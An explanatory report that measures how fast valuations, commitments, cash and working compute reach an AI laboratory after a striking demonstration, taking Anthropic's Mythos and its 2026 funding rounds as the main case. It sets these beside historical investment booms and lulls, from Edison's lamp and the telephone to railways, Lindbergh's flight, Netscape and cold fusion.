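# How Quickly Investment and Computing Power Move to an AI Laboratory After a Striking Demonstration

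## What counts as a demonstration, and how the speed of funding is measured

Training the most capable general AI models takes enormous computing power (compute). The companies and divisions that train them, known as frontier laboratories, raise much of the money from investors, lenders and their own suppliers. New funding often follows a striking new model. The speed of this funding matters to rivals, to chip makers planning production, and to governments that want rules in place before a laboratory can afford its next, larger model.

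In early April 2026 the American laboratory Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that could reportedly find and exploit flaws in a wide range of critical software. By 15 April several investors had offered to put money in at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). That was over twice the $350 billion valuation at which Anthropic had raised money in February. The offers came within two weeks of the unveiling, though the timing doesn't prove that Mythos prompted them. Anthropic had accepted none of them, so they had not yet brought it any money or additional chips.

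### What a demonstration is

A demonstration is a public showing or release that lets outsiders see a new capability. An announcement alone does not count, because investors can discount it as they would any other claim from a company seeking funding.

A leaked report makes the response harder to time because it gives some investors the news early. If half the market reads about a model two weeks before its release, prices will have moved before release day, and anyone who measures from that day will find a weak response or none. Commercial success shows that customers will pay for a product, but they may do so even if it has no new capability, and success builds up over months, which leaves no clear date to measure from. A research paper may contain the same discovery as a later demonstration, but few investors can judge it. It counts as a demonstration when it comes with a system that outsiders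 can try or watch at work.

Mythos is a borderline case. *Anthropic weighs funding offers at over $900 billion valuation, tops OpenAI* (Ghaffary, Mascarenhas and Ludlow, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for wide release and let a limited group of companies test it on their own systems. It qualifies as a demonstration because outsiders saw the capability, but most of the people bidding for shares probably did not and had to rely on what the testers and Anthropic told them.

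### From a new price to running chips

Repricing, a change in what investors will pay for a company or its rivals, comes first, before any new money reaches the company. Public shareholders can reprice a laboratory's listed suppliers and competitors within minutes, but the laboratory itself usually has no traded shares. Anthropic had none when, on 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company lodges with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The price range in it was still blank. Observers of an unlisted laboratory must rely on rougher signals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used prediction markets, which marked Anthropic down by about 4% on its third-quarter revenue.

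Offers follow, mostly from venture funds, large asset managers and sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states. Singapore's GIC, for instance, led Anthropic's February round with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). An offer includes a valuation, which can be stated as pre-money or post-money. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new investment, and the post-money valuation adds the investment to it. In February Anthropic raised $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which is equivalent to the $380 billion post-money valuation in its headline. The new investors got 30/380 of the company, or just under 8%. Comparing one round's pre-money valuation with the next round's post-money valuation exaggerates the rise.

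A signed commitment is a contract to supply money or computing capacity, often in instalments or subject to conditions. Important sources of these commitments include the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that own most data centres. In April 2026 Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic and up to $30 billion more if the laboratory met performance targets, while Amazon committed $5 billion and planned to add another $20 billion over time.

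Cash comes later, sometimes when the round closes and sometimes over years. Lenders play a large part at this stage, though much of what they lend goes to the laboratory's suppliers. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some loans are even less direct, such as the roughly $35 billion of debt that Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced to a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic. A laboratory that lists on a stock exchange can also raise cash directly from public shareholders.

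Working capacity comes last, usually long after the contract. Cape Fear Advisors describe one data-centre lease that appears in a July filing, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028. Cash can accumulate in the meantime. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, with compute commitments of roughly $800 billion.

### What a headline sum contains

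Funding announcements usually lead with one large number, and that number can mix several kinds of money.

A funding round may include money that was already committed. Anthropic's May 2026 round came to $65 billion, but Anthropic disclosed that $15 billion of this had already been committed by hyperscalers, so the new money was $50 billion. The February round also included a smaller amount of earlier money, part of what Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia had promised the previous November, according to the table of rounds in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Adding up the announced totals would count these sums twice.

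Other money is conditional on milestones, including funding from both Google and Amazon, according to the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Anthropic redacted the revenue targets for Google's funding and the capacity units for Amazon's, so outsiders cannot work out how likely the later instalments are. Two promises can also overlap. Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares when Anthropic lists, but using it would shrink a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

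Some of the money invested in a laboratory goes back to the investor. A cloud company buys a stake in a laboratory, and the laboratory agrees to spend a similar amount on that company's cloud. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, called this "circular spending" and compared public figures for investment with the spending promised in return. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had promised it at least $4 billion, before counting any promise attached to the latest $4 billion of investment. The promised spending has since grown much faster than the investment. By October 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion and Anthropic had committed at least $110 billion to Amazon's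 cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

At least one company in the FTC study said publicly that the investment and the cloud contract were separate transactions, negotiated by different teams. The companies' internal documents suggest that the two were linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that it risked little, since it could resell or use any machines it built for a partner that ran out of money.

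A laboratory that raises money for compute and receives compute through a circular deal has still got what it needed. But anyone who counts the investment as funding and the cloud contract as a further commitment has counted the same money twice. Circular deals also make the supplier's accounts harder to interpret. Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and also committed $30 billion to a financing of OpenAI. The market-research firm IDC (2026) concluded that the resulting revenue growth is real but hard to separate from the investment. Nobody has a full tally of such deals. Fortune (2025) pointed out that many of Nvidia's are individually too small for the company to have to report, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

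Some funding never arrives as cash. Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic under a lease, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of the rent. Rijo quotes the contract's rule that no amount drawn may "be paid in cash". A researcher who waits for cash will never record this funding as having arrived, even if the chips are already running.

### Delay, surge and concentration

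The delay to a stage is the time from the demonstration to the day the laboratory reaches that stage. One demonstration therefore has up to five delays: to repricing, the first offer, a signed commitment, cash and working capacity. When a stage stretches over months, whoever measures the delay has to choose one point, such as the first payment or the day half the money has arrived, and use it consistently.

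The surge is the extra money:

surge = funding observed − funding expected without the demonstration

Both terms must cover the same period and the same stage. Concentration is one laboratory's share of all AI funding or of all AI compute. A demonstration that makes investors keener on every laboratory produces a surge but may not change concentration. A laboratory's share can also rise without a surge if its rivals have a bad quarter.

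The measured speed of funding depends on which stage is counted, as an invented example shows. A laboratory called Alder demonstrates a new model on 1 March. On 11 March a venture fund offers to invest at twice Alder's last valuation. Alder signs a $20 billion round on 30 April, and the chips it pays for start operating on 1 September of the following year. The response took 10 days if measured to the offer, 60 days if measured to the signing, and 18 months if measured to the date the chips started operating.

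Suppose a cloud company had already promised $4 billion of the $20 billion the previous autumn, another $6 billion will be paid only if Alder meets revenue targets, and the remaining $10 billion arrives in cash at signing. Suppose also that Alder had planned to raise $8 billion in cash that spring anyway. New commitments total 20 − 4 = $16 billion, so the surge in new commitments is 16 − 8 = $8 billion. The surge in cash at signing is 10 − 8 = $2 billion. If investors signed $64 billion of new commitments to all AI laboratories that quarter, Alder's concentration was 16/64, or 25%.

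### Early talks, rising revenue and selective memory

In the invented case the expected $8 billion was given. In real cases nobody observes it, and three problems keep coming up.

Large deals take months to negotiate, so some of those signed after a demonstration were already under negotiation before it. The Broadcom agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, days before Anthropic unveiled Mythos. Had it taken effect two weeks later, it would have looked like a response. The price sometimes helps show when terms were agreed. Amazon made its commitment on 20 April, five days after Bloomberg reported the offers at $800 billion, but like Google that month, it invested at February's valuation of $350 billion. The two companies may have agreed terms before Mythos, or they may have received a discount because they also supply scarce chips, but the public record doesn't show which.

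The effect of revenue growth is harder to separate out, because revenue can grow quickly in the same weeks. Analysts usually quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) reported run-rate revenue above $30 billion, up from $14 billion in February (according to AllMind's table) and about $9 billion at the end of 2025. February's investors paid about 27 times run-rate revenue ($380 billion / $14 billion), and the April offers were at about the same multiple ($800 billion / $30 billion). By this measure, revenue growth accounts for the whole increase in price, with none attributable to Mythos.

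The result is different if the baseline is the trend in Anthropic's earlier valuations. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026) lists valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. They doubled roughly every four months, a pace that would have put Anthropic at around $530 billion by mid-April, some $270 billion below the offers. Neither baseline is clearly right. The ratio of valuation to revenue had been falling, from as much as 37 in September, so even an unchanged ratio in April may include some effect of the new model. The valuation trend, however, doesn't reflect the sharp acceleration in revenue after February. A general investment boom also makes both comparisons harder to interpret. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, before anyone outside a small circle could have seen Mythos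 at work.

People who study funding after demonstrations tend to start from the famous booms and look back for the event that set them off. This leaves out demonstrations that impressed everyone but raised no money, which makes a rush of money look like the normal result. Researchers can avoid this bias by first choosing the demonstrations by a rule that ignores later funding, and then following every one of them. If a demonstration has not yet brought in money, the time elapsed so far is a minimum for the delay.

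Working backwards from a funding round to the most recent demonstration also makes the delays look too short. If a laboratory shows something new every two months, each round will close within two months of a demonstration, with an average delay of one month, even if investors ignore the demonstrations.

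## Private investment after earlier inventions, from railways to the internet

Earlier inventions are in one way better evidence than the AI laboratories, because their investors have already won or lost. Electric light is the most complete example. In the autumn of 1878, Thomas Edison claimed to have a practical electric light, and at the end of 1879 he showed one to outsiders. British investors could trade shares in the gas companies he threatened throughout that time, so the same market responded first to an announcement and then to a demonstration.

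### Three panics in gas shares

Victorian savers considered gas shares about as safe as any investment. Their first scare came in July 1877, over a Russian engineer's electric "candle". The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that one gas company's shares fell 16% and that shares in almost all the companies fell by an average of about 8%. The candle was an arc lamp, in which current jumps between two carbon rods. Its light was too harsh for living rooms but suited streets. Edison estimated that public lighting brought in less than a tenth of gas companies' revenue, according to Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future?* (2020), a study of early British electrical shares.

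Edison's claim was more threatening. He said he had "subdivided" the electric light, meaning that one generator could feed many small lamps suited to indoor use. No outsider had seen this work. On 7 October 1878, George Gouraud sent Edison a telegram from London that began "Panic in gas shares". The Times printed Edison's claim the next day. By that Saturday, gas shares had "in many instances" fallen by 5 to 10%, according to The Spectator. A longer article in the same issue gave falls of £3 to £17 a share and wondered why they were not far worse.

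The writer attributed this to the phonograph, Edison's previous invention, which had astonished the public so much that people were ready to believe anything he promised. Investors may now be similarly ready to believe a laboratory's claims if its last model impressed them.

The October figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Gouraud's telegram shows that the panic had begun before The Times printed the letter. The City of Glasgow Bank had also failed on 2 October, in one of the worst British bank collapses of the century, so some holders may have been selling gas shares out of general fear or a need for cash.

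Edison demonstrated the system fourteen months later at Menlo Park, his laboratory in New Jersey. He showed it to his company's investors on 27 December 1879 and to the public on New Year's Eve, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers project at Rutgers University. The London Times correspondent saw sixty lamps burn for seven hours and reported that two had been burning for ten days. His telegram appeared on Monday 29 December. By Saturday, gas shares had fallen "nearly ten per cent", according to The Spectator's news pages. An article in the same issue, *Mr. Edison's New Achievement*, put the fall at 5 to 10%.

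The magazine's own figures don't support that article's praise of gas shareholders for having grown wiser since the "mad scare" of 1878. It had reported falls of 5 to 10% in 1878 too, when there was no lamp to see, and the average fall in 1877 was just over 8%, over an invention that hardly threatened household gas. These are rough ranges from a weekly magazine, not adjusted for the rest of the market, so there could have been a modest difference between the panics that they don't show. But they don't suggest that investors took a working lamp much more seriously than a newspaper letter.

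The response to the lamp might have been small for several reasons. Gas share prices may already have reflected some of the fear, although they had been recovering early in 1879. Shareholders had also seen other electric lights flicker and disappoint. The demonstration showed that the lamp worked, but not whether it could beat gas on price. The Times correspondent put the cost of the light at one-fortieth of the price of gas. The Spectator did not believe this, because the estimate came from a workshop whose generators were already running and seemed to leave out the labour of minding an engine in every block of buildings. It also thought that gas companies could cut their prices and sell more gas for heating.

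### What a $3,500 share paid for

Edison's own backers were far more excited. Francis Upton, a physicist on Edison's staff, wrote to Elijah Wood Upton on 28 December 1879 that shares in Edison's light company had sold the day before for $3,500 each. Their par value (the nominal value printed on the share) was $100. He had also sold someone, for $50, the right to buy five of his own shares at $5,000 each within a week.

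Neither number supports a strong conclusion. The buyer of that option paid only $10 a share to bet that the price would rise by more than 43% in seven days, which is not evidence that the shares were worth $5,000. The sale at $3,500 may have come before the showing to investors, which took place in the evening of the same day. The New York Herald had in any case printed a long account of the lamp on 21 December. Upton held shares himself and was hoping to sell.

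The company received nothing from the sale, since a shareholder who sells existing shares keeps the proceeds. Edison had secured his development funding before the demonstration. His public statements in 1878 had attracted a group connected with the telegraph company Western Union, and they set up the Edison Electric Light Company on 16 October, about a week after the gas panic. It spent $130,000 on his research over the next two and a half years, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers. Its founders included a partner in the bank Drexel Morgan and a son-in-law of William Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt had a great deal of money in gas, so a stake in Edison's company was a form of insurance for him.

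After the demonstration, Edison still had trouble raising money for factories, even though the share price had reached 35 times par. Kennedy and Delargy, citing earlier histories, note that he could not find outside investors for lamp manufacturing, so he and his co-workers started a lamp factory with $10,000 of their own money and had put in only about $35,000 by 1883.

Building the first New York power station took much longer than the repricing. Edison formed a separate operating company in December 1880 and won permission to lay wires under the streets in April 1881, according to ETHW's *Edison and Pearl Street*. Construction began late that summer. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, the floors of a building on Pearl Street could not carry the generators, so crews had to rip them out and put in an iron frame. They dug trenches for some 80,000 feet of conductors and stopped for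 the winter when the ground froze. Service began on 4 September 1882, 32 months after the public demonstration. The property, station and wiring cost about $300,000, over twice what Edison Electric had spent on the research, and fees and overheads brought the total to more than $500,000.

Even then the station ran well below capacity. It had six generators, each able to supply about 1,200 lamps, but about 400 lamps were lit on the first day, according to the engineers' association IEEE. Customers paid nothing for electricity until early 1883, about three years after the demonstration.

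### The London boom of 1882

The largest sums went to companies in Britain rather than to Edison, and mostly for a different kind of lamp from his. Using stock-exchange records, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) found in *The False Start* that thirty-nine electrical ventures in London raised £2.2 million in cash from the public in 1882, or about $10.7 million at the exchange rate they use. Edison raised $1.8 million in total before 1886.

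Nearly half of the London money went to Anglo-American Brush and sixteen companies that had bought regional rights to its equipment. Brush mainly sold arc lamps. Its rise owed much to its own installations and to Robert Hammond, a licensee who lit foundries, workshops and public spaces with Brush equipment and publicized the work widely. Hammond also fitted his own London house with incandescent lamps, the type that Edison and the Englishman Joseph Swan had developed, in which current heats a thin filament inside a glass bulb.

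Menlo Park probably helped to make electricity exciting, but people who bought Brush shares could see closer and more recent lights. The boom was therefore not simply a delayed response to Edison's demonstration two years earlier. London was also in a speculative mood. According to a note in Kennedy and Delargy's earlier study, The Economist estimated at the time that Canadian land had drawn four or five times as much money that year as electricity.

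The New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, a report from its London correspondent reprinted in July 1882, said that Brush shares of £4 had sold for £39 and that investors were applying for three times as many shares as the new companies offered. The £4 was only the part already paid. Most electrical companies sold shares in instalments, and buyers were legally bound to pay the rest whenever the directors "called" for it. Investors therefore took on large commitments on top of the £2.2 million in cash.

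Brush then wasted the cash its licensees had paid for their rights. In August 1882 the directors distributed all of it to shareholders as a special dividend and also gave themselves a bonus. They assured shareholders that the company still had ample reserves, but these turned out to be shares in the licensees, counted at nominal value, and their market value had collapsed. In December the directors called on holders of partly paid shares for more money to repay bank loans they had not disclosed. The directors and their friends owed nothing because their shares were fully paid.

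By early 1884 a Brush share on which investors had paid £8 was worth £1. All but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation by the end of 1885, and their shareholders recovered less than 10% of their money. Other companies did little better. Maxim-Weston Electric raised £131,575 from share sales and paid back about £23,100, or 18%, in dividends and liquidation payments. The lamp maker formed by merging Swan's and Edison's British businesses was a rare success and sold to rich households, theatres and ocean liners.

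The losses made it hard for electrical companies to raise more money. Maxim-Weston sought another £24,300 in 1883 and raised £6,075. Brush offered 5,000 new shares in 1887 and sold 1,354. Hammond wound up his own company in 1885 after everyone he approached had called electricity too risky. The surge in funding looks huge when measured over 1882 alone, but it would be smaller over a longer period because some of it came at the expense of funding in the next five years.

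Historians have often blamed the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882, which let local authorities buy out a private supplier after 21 years for little more than the value of its equipment. Kennedy and Delargy found in 2020 that neither the Act nor competition from gas had a perceptible effect on the industry's turbulent start in 1882. In a 2025 article, they concluded that the Act did hold back investment in later years, with exceptions. The two findings are compatible, since a law can discourage cautious investors after a mania without having affected the mania itself. New supply companies came to the market from 1887, as Parliament prepared to extend the 21 years to 42. Supply also proved a better business than the one the public had rushed into. The fourteen supply companies that local authorities bought out before 1914 had earned their shareholders an average of 12.84% a year.

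### The telephone's quiet three years

Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone on 4 August 1876, but investors showed little interest for three years. *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's comparison of investment in many new technologies, reports that Bell's company tried to sell shares in mid-1879 to pay for expansion. Buyers would pay only $50 for shares with a par value of $100.

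The telephone worked by 1878, when an exchange in New Haven, Connecticut, let any subscriber speak to any other. But nobody knew whether the courts would uphold Bell's patents, or whether his small company could survive competition from Western Union, which had its own telephone business and far more money.

Western Union and the Bell company settled their dispute in November 1879. *The Holding of the Business*, a chapter of Herbert Casson's 1910 history of the telephone, gives the terms. Western Union accepted Bell's patents, left the telephone business and sold Bell its network of 56,000 telephones in 55 cities. In return it got 20% of telephone rentals for seventeen years and a promise that Bell would stay out of telegraphy. Within months Bell shares were selling for $600.

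Bell had demonstrated nothing new in the meantime. The credit for the twelvefold jump belonged to the lawyers.

The $600 price also makes the amount of money involved seem larger than it was. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, Bell's company sold 2,000 shares for a total of $430,000, and only the last 500 sold for $600 each. Those 500 brought in $300,000, so the other 1,500 must have sold for about $87 on average, still below par. Casson wrote that the stock touched $1,000, but according to a later financial history, $600 was probably the highest price at which any considerable amount changed hands.

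The general public could not easily have bought shares either. Twelve people owned 56% of the company, and even the other shareholders held more than eleven shares each on average, worth about three years of an ordinary worker's wages at par. Trading became easier in 1881, under a successor company. Its shares rose from $145 that October to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884 and traded between roughly $200 and $230 in the late 1880s. The buyers at $600 probably waited some time for a profit, but telephone shares never had a crash like that of the electrical companies.

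Telephone exchanges were running before the company could sell a share at face value. Early capacity was cheap because a telephone network can start with a few dozen customers and grow, whereas a power station needs its building, generators and trenches before it can light one lamp. This let the telephone spread without an investment boom.

### Railways, and the long wait for the money to be spent

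In October 1829 the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a competition at Rainhill, near Liverpool, to find out whether locomotives were good enough to pull their trains. George and Robert Stephenson's Rocket won, and the directors chose locomotives. The line opened eleven months later, in September 1830. It could open that soon because the company had begun raising money in the 1820s, and by the time of the trials investors had paid for most of the railway and the track was nearly finished.

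The money for other railways came later. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010), a study of the British railway boom of the 1830s, places the excitement in 1835 and 1836, some six years after Rainhill. Part of the reason is that people were still learning from the line what railways were for. Engineers had developed the locomotive railway to move coal slowly over short distances, but passengers came in great numbers and provided most of the revenue, which surprised most enthusiasts. Several years of traffic on one thirty-mile line were probably better evidence for an investor than a week of trials, though still weak evidence for a national network.

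At the peak, investors committed to spend over 8% of Britain's annual output on railways, but they put down little of it in cash. A subscriber to the London and Southampton line, for example, paid £2 on a £50 share and promised the other £48 when the company called for it. For the whole mania of 1834 to 1837, which included banks and other ventures, The Economist later counted £150 million of nominal capital, of which investors had deposited £23 million, or about 15%.

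The companies then called in the money over years, and spending peaked in 1838 and 1839 at about 2% of national output a year. By then share prices had crashed and Britain was having a series of financial panics. Many shareholders would rather have stopped paying, but they had signed up to pay, and most had already put too much into half-built lines to walk away. By January 1840 investors had put £18 million into a group of major lines outside the three best established, and the market valued the shares in those lines at £14.9 million. Some shareholders paid others to take their shares.

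Investors kept their commitments after their enthusiasm faded, and almost all the railways of the 1830s were built. Parliament approved the London and Southampton in 1834, and the full line opened in May 1840, by then renamed the London and South Western. By the end of 1843, an original shareholder who had met every call and taken up every new issue had put in £95.50, almost twice the £50 first expected, and held shares worth £172.

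That line did better than most, but the group as a whole was profitable. Dividends on 52 established railways rose from 4.3% of invested capital in early 1843 to 7.3% by July 1847, when safe government bonds had been paying around 3%. The sceptics had been reasonable. John Stuart Mill doubted in 1836 that the London and Southampton and the Great Western could both be profitable, and construction did cost about twice the estimates, but demand happened to be strong enough to cover the overruns.

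The success of these lines set off the far larger mania of 1844 and 1845. Investors were now responding to dividends rather than to a new capability. Companies abandoned about half of the mileage that Parliament approved, but they still spent about twice as much as in the 1830s, and shareholders did badly. Odlyzko quotes The Economist, which in 1855 called the railways an honour to the country but, commercially, "great failures". Investors' returns depended heavily on how many other people backed new railways, since new lines competed for the same traffic.

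### Lindbergh's flight and Netscape's listing

A rising stock market can make it hard to tell how much investment a demonstration attracted, as it did after Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris on 20 and 21 May 1927. The flight proved that a well-built engine could run for over 33 hours without failing, but it proved little about airlines because the plane had one seat and no room for cargo. Shares in Wright Aeronautical, which made the engine, rose over the following months. Much larger sums came in 1928 and 1929, when promoters and banks formed aviation holding companies and sold their shares to the public.

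This boom had causes besides Lindbergh's flight, which gets the credit. US laws of 1925 and 1926 had already opened airmail to private contractors and set federal safety rules, which gave airlines a customer and made them somewhat more respectable. The Dow Jones index of leading industrial shares also more than doubled between the flight and the index's peak in September 1929. Promoters could have sold aviation shares in that market without Lindbergh, though perhaps not as many.

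Transcontinental Air Transport, an airline that hired Lindbergh as an adviser, began carrying passengers across the country in July 1929, 26 months after his flight. They flew by day and took trains at night. The airline lost money and merged in 1930 into the company that became TWA. By 1932 the crash had wiped out most of the value of the aviation shares sold in the boom.

People commonly date the internet boom from 9 August 1995, when the browser company Netscape sold its shares to the public. The offer price was $28, but the shares first traded at $71 and ended the day at $58.25. Netscape, which was sixteen months old and had yet to make a sustained profit, raised $140 million.

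Netscape's stock-market listing showed how much the public would pay for internet shares. It was not a technical demonstration like that of Edison's lamp, because Netscape had released a test version of its browser in October 1994 and anyone with a connection could already have seen what it did. Venture investors responded to the listing because they now knew they could sell a young internet company within a year or two. Annual US venture investment rose from around $8 billion in 1995 to over $100 billion in 2000. A researcher who counts only technical demonstrations will miss cases like this, in which one funding event triggers the next.

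The venture firm Kleiner Perkins put about $5 million into Netscape in 1994, before the company released its browser. Like Edison's first backers, it was relying on a track record, since Netscape's co-founder Marc Andreessen had helped write Mosaic, the browser that first made the web popular. Netscape's early shareholders did well, and AOL agreed to buy the company in November 1998 for $4.2 billion in shares. Investors who bought internet shares near the market's peak did badly. Most of those shares traded on the Nasdaq exchange, whose index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Some of the money had gone into physical networks, including roughly $100 billion of spending on long-distance fibre-optic cable in the United States that Odlyzko calls wasteful.

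### Cold fusion: money for a false result

In all these cases the invention worked. On 23 March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with an electrode of palladium, a rare metal, and said the apparatus gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Reporters could not check this claim by looking at the equipment, because the heat had to be checked by another laboratory.

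Investors had no cold-fusion company to buy, so some bought palladium, and its price jumped in the weeks after the announcement. The price also depended on demand unrelated to cold fusion. Palladium had already been in the news that winter because Ford planned to use it instead of platinum in catalytic converters.

Public money came almost as quickly. On 7 April, fifteen days after the press conference, Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold-fusion research, and the university then asked Congress for $25 million. On 1 May, physicists at a meeting in Baltimore reported a series of failed attempts to reproduce the result, and most of the field lost interest. Utah still opened its National Cold Fusion Institute in August. The institute closed in 1991 when the money ran out.

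Politicians committed money in about two weeks, while scientists took more than five to produce a convincing refutation. The legislature was not especially reckless by the standards of the gas panic or of Edison's first backers, who also acted on a claim that nobody had checked, but Edison's claim came true a year later. The speed of investment is therefore weak evidence of whether investors have recognised something real. The small sum also made a quick commitment easier. A claim that needed billions would have given doubters more time, since even a willing investor cannot build a power station in five weeks.

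### The delays side by side

The delays below run from the date in the first column. For Netscape, that is the date of its browser's test release, and its stock market listing counts as the first price movement.

| Demonstration | First price movement | First large sum | First working capacity | What became of investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways: Rainhill trials, October 1829 | About 6 years to the share boom | About 6 years; spending peaked after about 9 | 11 months for the Liverpool line, which already had its money; over 10 years for London to Southampton | Good returns on lines of the 1830s, poor on those of the 1840s |
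| Telephone: Bell, August 1876 | About 3 years, at half of par | About 3 years | About 18 months (New Haven exchange) | Volatile prices but no general collapse |
| Electric light: Menlo Park, December 1879 | Within a week for gas shares | 14 months before the demonstration in New York; over 2 years after it in London | 32 months (Pearl Street) | Buyers of the Brush licensees lost over 90% |
| Aviation: Lindbergh, May 1927 | Months | 1 to 2 years | 26 months (coast-to-coast service) | Heavy losses by 1932 |
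| Internet: Netscape's browser, October 1994 | 10 months | 10 months | None needed, as the browser already worked | Early Netscape holders gained; late buyers of internet shares lost heavily |
| Cold fusion: Utah, March 1989 | Days to weeks, in palladium | 15 days | Never | Utah's money produced no usable technology |

The table includes railways, electric light, aviation and Netscape because a boom followed each, the telephone because investment came late, and cold fusion because the claim was false. Six cases chosen for these reasons can't establish an average delay, but the gaps between stages within a single case are more trustworthy. When the money had to pay for heavy construction, as with Pearl Street and the London to Southampton line, capacity took years to arrive even after investors had signed.

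## Why capital sometimes rushes in and sometimes waits

Most of the inventions in that table are famous partly for what happened to their investors, so they can't show how often a new technology sets off a boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore compared the famous cases with important inventions that never attracted speculators.

### Inventions that never had a boom

Goldfarb and Kirsch drew their sample from research on "long waves", the theory that major inventions drive economic cycles lasting decades. That research selects inventions for their economic importance, whether or not anyone speculated in them. The main sample has 58 inventions that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They used these to build their explanation of booms, then tested it, unchanged, on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. The two groups together make up the 88 technologies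 the publisher cites.

The book's introduction doesn't give the share of the 58 that had a boom and bust, which would depend on where one drew the line. Goldfarb and Kirsch measure speculation by its "frothiness". In their opening comparison of four inventions, radio had an extreme boom and bust, television and the telephone had milder ones, and insulin had none, although it saved the lives of many diabetic children. A share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932.

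Booms may also end in a crash less often than the famous cases suggest. PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down* summarizes the economist William Goetzmann's research on 42 stock markets from 1900 to 2014. After a market had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gains only about 10% of the time. The research covered whole markets, and the shares of a single new industry are usually more volatile.

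### The four factors

Goldfarb and Kirsch's first factor is uncertainty, especially about who will profit from an invention. In the early 1920s everyone could hear that radio worked, but nobody knew how to make money from it. Department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, RCA broadcast programmes to sell its radio sets, and dozens of other companies made receivers. Each approach gave a different group of investors something to buy, which pushed up share prices across the sector. Bell's telephone patents had the opposite effect, because they made rival telephone companies a poor investment.

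The second factor is the presence of pure-play companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on one technology and whose shares investors can trade. Shares in General Motors are a weak bet on electric cars because the company makes many other vehicles.

The third factor is a good story, and human flight made a better one than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. Demonstrations affect this factor most, because they can persuade many investors of the same thing at once. Goldfarb and Kirsch count 127 stock-market listings of aviation companies in the wave that followed Lindbergh's flight. A public event can also end a story's appeal, as the Hindenburg disaster did for airships.

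The last factor is novice investors, who may be new to investing or only to the industry. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, can be novices too. Funds less than five years old made 10% of American venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

Electric lighting shows how the factors work together. On 29 April 1879, Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. The technology and the excitement were much the same as in London, where Brush shares later boomed and crashed. But in Cleveland, a small group of local businessmen who knew Brush supplied the money and mostly kept their shares. The city had no stock exchange until 1900, and about forty dubious lighting companies tried to raise money there, apparently with little success. The London exchange would list any share people wanted to trade, and it settled trades every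 two weeks, so speculators could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before payment was due. Cleveland and London differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a company can raise money promptly without a boom if people with money to invest already know the inventor.

The evidence for the four factors is weaker than it looks. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if novices had flooded in and a story had circulated, so two of their four causes are part of the definition. Their claim is more informative when applied to booms and busts in general. Knowing what happened next also makes it hard to judge how good a story was in 1920. Goldfarb and Kirsch tested a fixed theory on 30 new cases, which helps, but they knew how most of those had turned out too.

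*New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2019), a press release from the authors' own university, claims that the four conditions help separate speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance". The book claims only that the factors raise the odds of a bubble, and one chapter discusses technologies that should have had bubbles but did not.

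The factors are also little help with timing. In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a Maryland Today interview published when the book came out in 2019, Goldfarb said a bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning. An investor who avoided AI for that reason would have missed at least seven years of growth.

### Why a rational price might rise and fall

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, tried to explain booms without assuming that investors are foolish. In their model, an old economy produces almost everything while a tiny new economy tries out an invention. Nobody knows whether the invention is more productive than the old methods. Investors at first expect no gain on average, and revise this estimate as they watch the new economy's results. If the estimate rises high enough, the whole economy adopts the invention and cannot go back.

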